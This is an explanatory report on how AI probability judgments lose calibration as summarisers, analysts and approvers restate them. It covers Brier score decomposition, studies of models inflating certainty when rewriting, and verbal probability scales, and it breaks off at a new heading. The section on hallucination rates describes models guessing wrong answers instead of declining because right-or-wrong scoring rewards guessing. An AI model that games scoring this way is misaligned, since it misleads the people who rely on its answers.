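# What happens to the calibration of AI judgments in layered human review

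## What is calibration, and what is a review chain?

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster, whether a person or an AI model, is calibrated if about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. A review chain is the series of steps, by people or other models, between a model's judgment and the decision based on it. Even if an organisation has checked that its model is calibrated, the decision-maker may receive a judgment that isn't, because others have summarised the model's judgment, put it into words, adjusted it and approved it along the way.

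### Scoring a probability

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because it is consistent with the event happening or not happening. Checking calibration requires many cases, and the result can depend on which cases are chosen.

Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. They lack resolution, the extent to which a set of forecasts separates cases that turn out differently.

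The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, measures both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The score is also "strictly proper", as Wang, Wang and Deng note in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual belief.

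Suppose a model assigns 70% in each of 100 cases and the event happens in 70 of them. In those 70, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.3, which squares to 0.09. In the other 30, the gap is 0.7, which squares to 0.49. The average squared gap is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If someone restates every case as 90%, the squared gap falls to 0.01 for the 70 hits but rises to 0.81 for the 30 misses, and the average rises to 0.25. If a cautious editor flattens every case to 50% instead, the average is also 0.25. Both changes raise the average by 0.04 because both move the forecast 20 points away from the observed frequency, and the increase is the square of that distance.

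The algebra behind this is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in full. Group the forecasts by their stated probability p, and let q be the frequency with which the events in a group happen. The group's expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The piece (p − q)² is the cost of miscalibration. The piece q(1 − q) stays the same whatever number anyone writes on the group. Write ȳ for the overall frequency of the events. Averaged over all groups, q(1 − q) equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the average of (q − ȳ)², and so:

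**Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty**

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average of (q − ȳ)², the spread of the groups' real frequencies around the overall rate. Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on the events. It is largest when they happen half the time, and a set of near-certain events gives every forecaster a low Brier score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses this split to judge model forecasts of prediction-market questions and traces it to a 1973 paper by Murphy. It warns that a low Brier score alone doesn't show how much information a model extracts from a question.

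A single group of cases has no resolution to lose. If the model also assigns 30% to another 100 cases, and 30 of them happen, then half of all 200 cases happen.

| What the reader receives | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30%, as the model gave them | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 10% (inflated) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% throughout (flattened) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

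The flattened and inflated forecasts get the same score again, but only the inflated ones can be corrected. The flattened forecasts are perfectly calibrated but uninformative, because every case gets 50% and no rule can recover the two groups from that. The inflated forecasts are miscalibrated, but they still separate the likelier cases from the less likely, so anyone with a record of past outcomes could learn to read 90% as 70%. Correcting stated probabilities with a rule fitted to past outcomes is called recalibration.

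*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also shows that resolution equals the variance of the forecasts after recalibration. So a later step that uses only the stated number can preserve or lower resolution but can't raise it. To raise it, someone has to add a fact about the case that the number didn't already reflect.

In real data too, one forecaster can be better calibrated than another but have worse resolution. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, by now an old model, on 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. It measured calibration by expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between each bin's average stated probability and its observed frequency, weighting bins by size. The model's error was 0.104, against 0.055 for the human crowd.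 A standard recalibration cut it to 0.034, better than the crowd. But the model's Brier score fell only from 0.146 to 0.129, compared with the crowd's 0.061, because the recalibrated model was still far worse than the crowd at telling which events would happen.

Forecasts with equal Brier scores can also have different consequences. Suppose that in the earlier 100 cases at 70%, a precaution costs 80 and averts a loss of 100, so it pays only when the risk is above 80%. A reader who sees 90% buys it every time, spending 8,000 to avert losses of 7,000. At a price of 60, that reader comes out 1,000 ahead, while a reader who sees 50% never buys and misses the gain. Wang and colleagues therefore report calibration error alongside the Brier score. An overconfident forecaster can still earn a good Brier score by separating likely events from unlikely ones, but anyone who weighs the stated risk against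 the price of a precaution may choose wrongly if the stated risk is off.

### Calibration, expressed certainty and faithfulness

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, and faithfulness is how accurately a rewritten text conveys its source. Readers can judge both without knowing the outcomes. People often treat evidence about one of the three as evidence about another.

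Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a supplier will miss a delivery date, and a summary reads "The supplier will miss the date." The summary is unfaithful because it makes the claim sound more certain than its source did, which is called certainty inflation. It is also worse calibrated than the model if 70% of such deliveries run late. If 95% run late, however, the summary is, by luck, closer to the actual rate than the model's estimate.

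That possibility is real, because some model judgments are too low. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of published biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true by design. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, yet their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. A summariser who made each hypothesis sound somewhat likelier would have misreported these judgments but improved their calibration.

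However, a summariser who made every statement more emphatic in the direction it already leaned would have turned "probably not" into "no", and moved low figures that were already too low further from the truth. So "inflation" can mean raising the probability of the claim or making the verdict firmer, and for any probability below 50%, a firmer verdict means a lower probability.

A faithful copy of a miscalibrated judgment is as miscalibrated as the original. It still has a large advantage over a distortion that happens to improve calibration, because someone can later compare the copied figures with outcomes and correct them. If a summariser exaggerates by different amounts in different cases, there is no stable error to correct.

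*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, the probability that one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. A model might give 60% to one diagnosis and either put the remaining 40% on a single rival or spread it over a dozen. In both cases, the summary "most likely diagnosis, 60%" reports the model's confidence accurately but omits how the other 40% is distributed, which a doctor would want to know when choosing the next test.

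### What happens along the chain

The supplier case can go through a chain of five: model, summariser, analyst, supervisor and approver. The model gives 70% and two pages of reasons. The summariser, which may be another model, shortens this to a paragraph and may leave out the figure. The analyst puts the judgment into words for a briefing ("likely to be late") and adjusts it after a phone call to the supplier. The supervisor combines it with assessments from two other teams. If the combined risk crosses a threshold, the case goes to a further reviewer, which is called escalation. Finally, the approver signs off, meaning that a named person approves the judgment for use, and the purchasing department receives the instruction "Plan for late delivery."

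A handoff is the passing of the judgment from one step to the next, whether as a number, a sentence or a coloured cell in a spreadsheet. Layering is building on an earlier assessment without carrying its uncertainty forward, as when next month's assessment treats the late delivery as settled and bases a production forecast on it.

So the operations to follow are rewriting, putting into words, adjusting, combining, escalating and signing off. The split of the Brier score suggests what each could do. A summariser or an editor who works only from the model's judgment can distort the probability or blur cases together but cannot improve resolution. If the editor writes "likely" for cases at 60% and cases at 80%, the reader can no longer tell them apart, even if "likely" means 70% on average and is calibrated in that sense. The analyst's phone call may add information the model never had, though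 whether it helps depends on the analyst giving it the right weight. Combining can also add information if the teams know different things.

Escalation changes which cases a reviewer sees. Probabilities that are calibrated over all the cases the model sees may not be calibrated over those that reach a senior reviewer, if escalation depended on anything besides the probability itself. Sign-off often rounds a probability very coarsely, to a yes or a no. Every decision eventually needs some rounding like this, but it causes problems when people later in the chain treat the rounded version as the original judgment.

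Forecasters test a step by its forecast value added, which is the change in error from the forecast that entered the step to the one that left it. If the model's figures have an error of 0.21 and the analyst's adjusted figures have an error of 0.19 on the same cases, the analyst's step removed 0.02 of error. If the adjusted figures have an error of 0.23, the organisation should have kept the model's figures. The test needs a recorded figure from before and after the step, so it can't be used when the second link in a chain turns the numbers into prose.

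### How well calibrated models are in late 2026

All this assumes that the AI's initial judgment is calibrated. That is now a fair assumption for some models on some tasks, but it is badly wrong for others.

Forecasting is the favourable case for AI calibration. Wang and colleagues built a test of 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from central-bank decisions to film openings, and let AI agents research them using only material published before that date. With research, GPT-6 Astra had a calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 0.110, which means that Opus 5.5's probabilities were off by an average of 11 percentage points. Their accuracy was nearly equal, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18, so an organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone would hardly notice the difference in calibration. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly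 calibrated forecaster would show an error of around 0.05 with only 287 forecasts spread over ten bins, so GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were about as well calibrated as this test can detect.

Good calibration on one set of questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Dai and colleagues tested recalibration rules fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions on questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. A standard rule raised the calibration error of the open model Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, while their own method, which also uses the text of the question, lowered it to 0.059.

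Models can do far worse when they predict their own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. An audit left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, well above the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Splitting the score using the paper's five probability bands gives roughly 0.27 for reliability, 0.01 for resolution and 0.09 for uncertainty, so miscalibration accounts for most of it.

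The ranking still had some value. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. However, the model chose the problems by its own high ratings, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates favours overestimates. The gap between its ratings and its results would probably be smaller on a list that somebody else drew up. Still, the GPT-5.6 Sol family was much too confident about its own proofs and too hesitant about biological hypotheses, so a reviewer can't carry a single correction for its confidence from one task to another.

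Many judgments enter a chain without a probability attached. For these, the nearest available measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual-knowledge benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports this as a "hallucination rate", which it defines as wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November, gives 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are well below the 92% that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in September.

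These percentages cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so an 11% rate on the rest means fewer than five wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply about 65 right and 17 wrong per 100. Excluding partial answers and questions the models declined, about one in fourteen of Carbon's answers was wrong, compared with about one in five of Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 also gave more correct answers, so neither answering more often nor declining more often is simply better.

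Hu and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to right-or-wrong scoring. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. The Artificial Analysis benchmark subtracts wrong answers from right ones in its main score, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Even then, a model can state a guess that is only 55% likely to be right without any caveat, which leaves the summariser with no expressed doubt to preserve.

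## What happens to expressed doubt when models summarise and rewrite a judgment?

A model that summarises or rewrites a judgment often removes expressed doubt, such as the "possible" in "possible pneumonia" or the "may" in "the drug may help". In tests of one or a few rewritings, most models made texts sound more certain more often than they made them sound less certain. In much longer chains, hedged and assertive texts both drifted towards a middling level of certainty. These findings are compatible, given the differences in starting texts and number of steps.

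All of this evidence concerns faithfulness and not calibration, because none of the studies checked whether the patient had pneumonia or the drug helped.

### A single rewriting

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings and to rewrite them as a New York Times journalist would. The same models paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and also rewrote them in simple language for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each source with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and judged which stated its main finding more confidently, if either did. In one pair, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" had become "The heart is a normal size."

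Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. The range was 44% to 75% for news rewriting and 12.5% to 38% for the X-ray sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But Llama 3.3 70B lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it, and on the scientific findings both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

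Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the most hedged scientific findings sound more certain, and 20% to 50% of the most assertive ones sound less certain. Some of this is unavoidable, because a heavily hedged sentence has little room to become more hedged. But the two groups were the same size, so lack of room alone doesn't explain why more findings gained certainty than lost it.

Larger models preserved certainty somewhat better, but not consistently. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of news rewrites, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The full-size GPT-5.4 changed it in 46%, about the same as GPT-5.4 nano, but unlike nano it lowered certainty more often (about 31% of cases) than it raised it (15%). Inflated certainty is therefore common among these models but not universal, and a newer or larger model could mostly raise certainty or mostly lower it.

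The judge's ratings are a weak point in this evidence. The 129 people who checked a sample showed low agreement about which of two sentences sounded surer (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The judge tracked their average opinion better than a typical individual did, but it also reported differences that weren't there. On 100 pairs of scientific sentences written to express equal certainty, a simpler version of the judge rated the second text surer nine times and less sure four times. An error rate of around 13% can't account for changes in 44% to 75% of news rewrites, but it could account for most of the lowest X-ray figure.

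Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, followed individual findings through longer documents without using a model as a judge. They used a list of phrases such as "likely", "cannot exclude" and "no evidence of" to extract 9,184 findings, each with its level of certainty, from 1,200 clinical documents. Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then summarised the documents for the next clinician and rewrote them in plain language for patients.

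Without special instructions, the models kept 33% to 55% of the findings. Of those they kept, 34% to 46% still had their original level of certainty, 38% to 45% had become definite statements, and 1% to 2% had become more hedged. Multiplying the first two rates shows that 11% to 24% of all the original findings were kept with their certainty unchanged. A summary has to leave things out, but a clinician who never reads "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" doesn't know there was an alternative to rule out.

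Of the 9,184 findings, 3,233 are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which express certainty. The published rates don't separate these from the hedged findings, so the share of real hedges that became definite could be higher or lower than two in five. Between 7% and 16% of the retained findings also fall into none of the reported categories. Still, shifts to a definite statement outnumbered shifts to a more hedged one by at least 17 to 1 in every uninstructed test. In most of those tests, they would remain more common even if every unclassified finding had become more hedged.

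A made-up example shows how such changes could affect calibration. Suppose a hospital's reports list 100 findings as definite, of which 95 are real, and 100 as possible, of which 30 are real. A summariser restates 40 of the possible findings, chosen at random, as definite. The summaries now contain 140 definite findings, of which 95 + 12 = 107 are real, or 76%. A doctor who trusts definite findings will be wrong about them almost five times as often as before. Because the summariser changed only some of the hedges, the doctor can't tell from the summaries which definite findings to doubt.

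### Claims that become broader

A summary can also keep every hedge and still overstate a finding by broadening the claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading scientific and medical journals. Human coders looked for three kinds of broadening: a claim about a measured group becoming a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result becoming present-tense, and a description becoming a recommendation.

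One trial, for example, found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at two specified doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose and duration.

Six of the ten models produced such generalised conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did. The worst were ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B. Their summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained 26 to 73 more such conclusions than the abstracts did, depending on the model and the prompt. The three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. All ten models are now old. The coding is also strict, since it counts a change of tense as broadening even when the evidence would support the present tense.

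Many of the broadened claims still contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so they could have passed a test of expressed certainty. This matters for calibration because a probability belongs to a particular claim. If a model gives 70% to "this supplier will miss Friday's delivery" and a summary attaches the 70% to "this supplier delivers late", the summary has changed the forecast even though the number is the same.

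### How human writers compare

People exaggerate research too. According to Belem and colleagues, earlier studies suggest that press releases, news and social media exaggerate around 30% of the scientific findings they cover.

For a closer comparison, the researchers ran their judge on journalists' versions of the scientific findings they had given the models. The journalists' versions differed in certainty from their sources in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison probably favours the journalists. The pairs come from a dataset in which raters scored how closely each news sentence matched the scientific one. The researchers used only the close matches, which may have excluded the worst human distortions. The journalists also had whole articles to work from, while the models had one sentence.

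Peters and Chin-Yee had a better-matched comparison: 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. (Odds aren't probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries had generalised, odds 4.85 times as high would mean about 55% of the models' summaries.)

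Whether a model preserves doubt less well than a person depends on the person. A specialist writing for other specialists has little reason to exaggerate. But a press officer wants attention, and officials may want support for a policy, as with the public summaries of intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2002. An organisation that replaces a careful analyst's summaries with a model's may lose more hedges than one that replaces a press officer's.

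### Repeated rewriting

In a review chain, one summary often becomes the source for the next. When Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, the scientific findings changed mostly at the first step, but the X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed about the same. This may be because the X-ray sentences had three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the scientific findings, which left more for later steps to remove, but the researchers didn't establish this.

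Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 steps. At each step a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. They ran each chain 100 times.

One chain began with an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, which contained 26 tracked details. By the end, the text was about 50 words long and kept about nine of those details. The name of the city always remained, but the two hedges, one of which said that the budget was "likely to increase", typically disappeared after about one step.

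Another experiment used ten versions of a short passage about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative ("speculative") to absurdly sure ("mathematical fact"). On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the tentative versions had become more assertive and the assertive ones less so. All ten averaged about 4.4, with only 0.6 points between the highest and lowest.

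The researchers then gave about 200 people either original texts or versions that had been through the chain. People found the processed passages more credible, whether the original was tentative or assertive. They also rated the level of confidence as more appropriate, with scores on a seven-point scale rising from 3.7 to 4.7 for the tentative passage and from 3.7 to 4.4 for the assertive one. Yet the processed tentative passage no longer expressed its author's level of doubt. People who read the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the processed version, which had lost some of the answers.

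The originals in the sweetener test were deliberately extreme, so readers may have preferred the processed versions partly because those were better written. Readers noticed that the shortened library article gave them less information. But they could not tell from the text that its expressed certainty had changed, and nobody could have detected the change from their ratings.

### Why short and long chains seem to disagree

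The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Source texts | Instruction | What it measures | Rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | Scientific findings and X-ray sentences | Paraphrase, simplify or write as news | Which of two texts sounds surer | 1 to 5 |
| Du and colleagues | Clinical documents with varied levels of certainty | Summarise for clinicians or rewrite for patients | Certainty attached to each finding | 1 |
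| Peters and Chin-Yee | Research abstracts and articles | Summarise | Breadth of the conclusions | 1 |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Ten versions of one passage | Share the important parts | Assertiveness of each text, from 0 to 10 | 100 |

Differences in the source texts probably explain most of the disagreement. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a set that a classifier had labelled uncertain, and the clinical documents also contained many hedges. The sweetener passages evenly covered the whole range of certainty, including claims far more assertive than a radiologist would normally make. If rewriting pulls every text towards the same middle level of certainty, a test on mostly hedged texts will mostly find inflation. Certainty in the scientific findings moved in both directions after a single step.

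The studies also measure different things. Belem and colleagues count how many texts changed, however slightly, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measure the texts' average assertiveness, and only at every tenth step. Many hedged texts could become slightly more assertive at the first step without the average ever rising above a moderate level.

A toy model shows how one process can produce both results. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to these studies. Express a probability p as its log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Suppose that each rewriting multiplies the log-odds by a and then adds b:

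**new L = a × L + b**

The first case is b = 0, starting from a judgment of 70%, which is a log-odds of 0.85. Three steps with a = 1.3 multiply this by about 2.2, giving 1.86, or 87%. Three steps with a = 0.5 divide it by eight, giving 0.11, or 53%. So values of a above 1 move a judgment away from 50%, and values between 0 and 1 move it towards 50%.

With b = 0, however, exaggeration makes low probabilities lower, so three steps at a = 1.3 would turn 30% into 13%. Cutting "possible" from "possible pneumonia" can instead turn an unlikely diagnosis into a near-certain one. Modelling this requires a positive b, which raises the probability of every claim. With a = 1 and b = 1, three steps turn 30% into 90%.

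When a is between 0 and 1, the chain settles at a log-odds of b/(1 − a), whatever it started from. To see why, look for the value that a step leaves unchanged, by solving L = aL + b. Each step then multiplies the remaining distance from that value by a, so the distance shrinks towards nothing. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the chain settles at 0.6, or about 65%:

| Starting probability | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
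|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 71% | 66% |
| 20% | 40% | 59% | 63% |

Running this chain repeatedly on a wide range of claims would suggest that it gives them all similar levels of confidence. Someone who tested it only once, on claims that mostly started below 65%, would report that it inflates certainty.

After five steps, the two claims in the table are at 66% and 63%. No ordinary wording will distinguish them, and recalibration cannot restore the lost resolution. In the sweetener chains, the assertive versions still ended slightly higher on average than the tentative ones (4.5 against 4.3), but a reader of a single text could not have detected the difference.

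Real rewriting is also less regular than the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made about a fifth of the most assertive scientific findings even more assertive, whereas a steady pull towards the middle would make them less so. An assertiveness score of 4.4 is also not a probability of 44%, so the experiments don't provide values for a or b.

### How much depends on the prompt

The level at which a long chain settles may reflect the instruction more than any general property of models. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour, makes this criticism of "telephone game" experiments, in which agents pass a message along a line. In one experiment, the original researchers told 15 agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed those words, the message lost its original meaning significantly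 faster. The result didn't differ significantly from a run in which the auditors told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible.

That test measured similarity of meaning, not certainty, but the same criticism applies here. An instruction to share "the important parts" encourages the model to delete whatever seems secondary, which may well include the hedges. The figure of 4.4 comes from one instruction, one model and one topic, and with a different combination it could settle elsewhere or not settle at all.

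The audit's broader criticism is that we can learn little about human society from such simulations, partly because the agents have no memory and simply rephrase what they receive. This matters less for an automated pipeline, which is often a series of models that do the same kind of rephrasing.

How much is lost also depends on the task. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. On news articles, one model lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. By the hundredth round of one Thai chain, a story about a lorry driver fined for losing his load had become one about a small car that received compensation. Tighter prompts and a lower temperature, which makes a model's wording less random, slowed the loss.

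Lowering the temperature doesn't always help, though. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but when Belem and colleagues removed the randomness, certainty distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly because of more inflated certainty. The studies used different models and measured different things, so an organisation would have to test how the setting affects the property it cares about.

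### Why models drop hedges

Compression may explain some of the lost doubt, because hedges take up space and a sentence remains grammatical without them. The library article lost its hedges almost at once as it shrank. But the models also changed the certainty of many scientific findings when they only had to paraphrase a sentence, and Belem and colleagues found that differences in length didn't fully explain the changes. Du and colleagues found more distortion in plain-language versions for patients than in summaries for clinicians, although summarising put more pressure on length.

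Genre conventions explain more of the pattern. When asked to write as journalists, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used science-news phrases such as "Scientists have discovered" and distorted certainty far more often than when they paraphrased. Clinicians expect hedges from one another, while patient leaflets use plain statements. Genre can't be the whole cause either, because the models also distorted certainty when paraphrasing, which has no obvious genre to imitate.

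In one apparent counterexample, four of the five models that Belem and colleagues tested distorted certainty less often when simplifying X-ray sentences for patients than when paraphrasing them. But only the simplification prompt told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, so those instructions, rather than the audience, may explain the difference.

Post-training, the stage at which developers tune a model partly on people's ratings of its answers, may also be a cause. Earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite found that human raters and the automated scorers trained on their ratings penalise expressions of uncertainty. But that research was about answering questions. None of these studies compared the same model's rewriting before and after post-training, which would be needed to settle whether post-training contributes there too.

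Two other explanations look weaker. One is that models strengthen claims they already believe, but Belem and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's belief in a finding and the change in its certainty. The other is that models misunderstand hedges. But when Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it picked the right one of five levels in 78% of cases. It mostly confused neighbouring levels such as "possible" and "probable", which doesn't explain why it so often turned hedged findings into definite ones.

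### Asking models to preserve certainty

Telling a model to keep hedges helps up to a point. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for the scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." Together these cut the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%, and the share of news rewrites from 64% to 42%. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but increases remained more common. Only the instruction that mentioned certainty made increases and decreases roughly equally common.

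About four in ten rewrites still overstated or understated the certainty of their sources, so a balanced average gives little assurance to someone who reads only one report.

Du and colleagues told their models to use only the source, add no new diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The share of retained findings with the right level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, to at most 63%. The models also retained more findings. In Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries for clinicians, the share of all findings that were retained with the right level of certainty rose from 24% to 42%. In its versions for patients, who are the least able to check the original, that share rose only from 11% to 16%.

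A general request for accuracy can even make overgeneralisation more likely. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Their instruction also never mentioned the scope of the claims, so it didn't specifically direct the models to keep a dose, a sample or a past tense.

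It therefore makes sense to name the property that the rewrite should preserve, but to expect many rewrites to lose it anyway. Anyone who relies on the stated certainty still has to compare the rewrite with its source, unless the chain passes along the probability in a separate field that no model rewrites.

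## What is lost when probabilities become words?

Turning a probability into a phrase can lower resolution, because the phrase covers a range of probabilities and the reader can't tell apart cases that the writer could. It can also break calibration, because the reader may have a different range in mind when turning the phrase back into a number. With a well-designed scale and a reader who follows it, the loss of resolution is small for most forecasters. The loss of calibration is probably larger, because many readers don't follow the scale even when it is in front of them.

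### The official scales

In a March 1951 estimate, US intelligence called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

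Kent and a colleague responded with a table that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. They had first tried eleven phrases, but concluded that the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary because colleagues opposed it.

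The agencies later adopted such a scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, sets out the current US scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203. The UK government's equivalent, the "probability yardstick", is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
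|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

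The US and UK scales share several words but define them differently. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale. The UK scale also has no term for some probabilities, including exactly 50%. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% to NATO, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). An 85% chance is therefore "likely" under all three definitions but "very likely" on the US scale.

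### What grouping does to a forecast

Under ICD 203, 62% and 79% both become "likely". Suppose a calibrated model assigns a probability of 62% to 100 events and 79% to another 100. Then 62 + 79 = 141 of the 200 events happen, or 70.5%. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70.5% is still calibrated, so grouping forecasts need not break calibration.

Putting the groups under one label reduces resolution. Each case now has a forecast 8.5 points away from its group's real frequency, which adds 0.085², or about 0.007, to the Brier score. In general, the increase equals the variance of the real frequencies among the cases that share a label, so it is zero only if those frequencies are all the same.

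Even an increase of 0.007 can change decisions. A precaution that costs 70 and averts a loss of 100 is worth buying at 79% but not at 62%. A reader who sees only "likely" buys it in all 200 cases and loses an expected 800 on the hundred at 62%. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, although a 5% risk justifies spending five times as much on prevention.

Calibration fails when the reader gives the label a value other than its real frequency. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 90% is 19.5 points too high on average, which adds another 0.038 to the Brier score, about five times as much as the grouping added. Even a reader who knows ICD 203 and takes the midpoint of its range, 67.5%, is three points too low. The right value depends on which cases fall under the label. If most of next month's "likely" cases are at 57%, the label's real frequency will fall even though the word stays the same.

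### What readers take the words to mean

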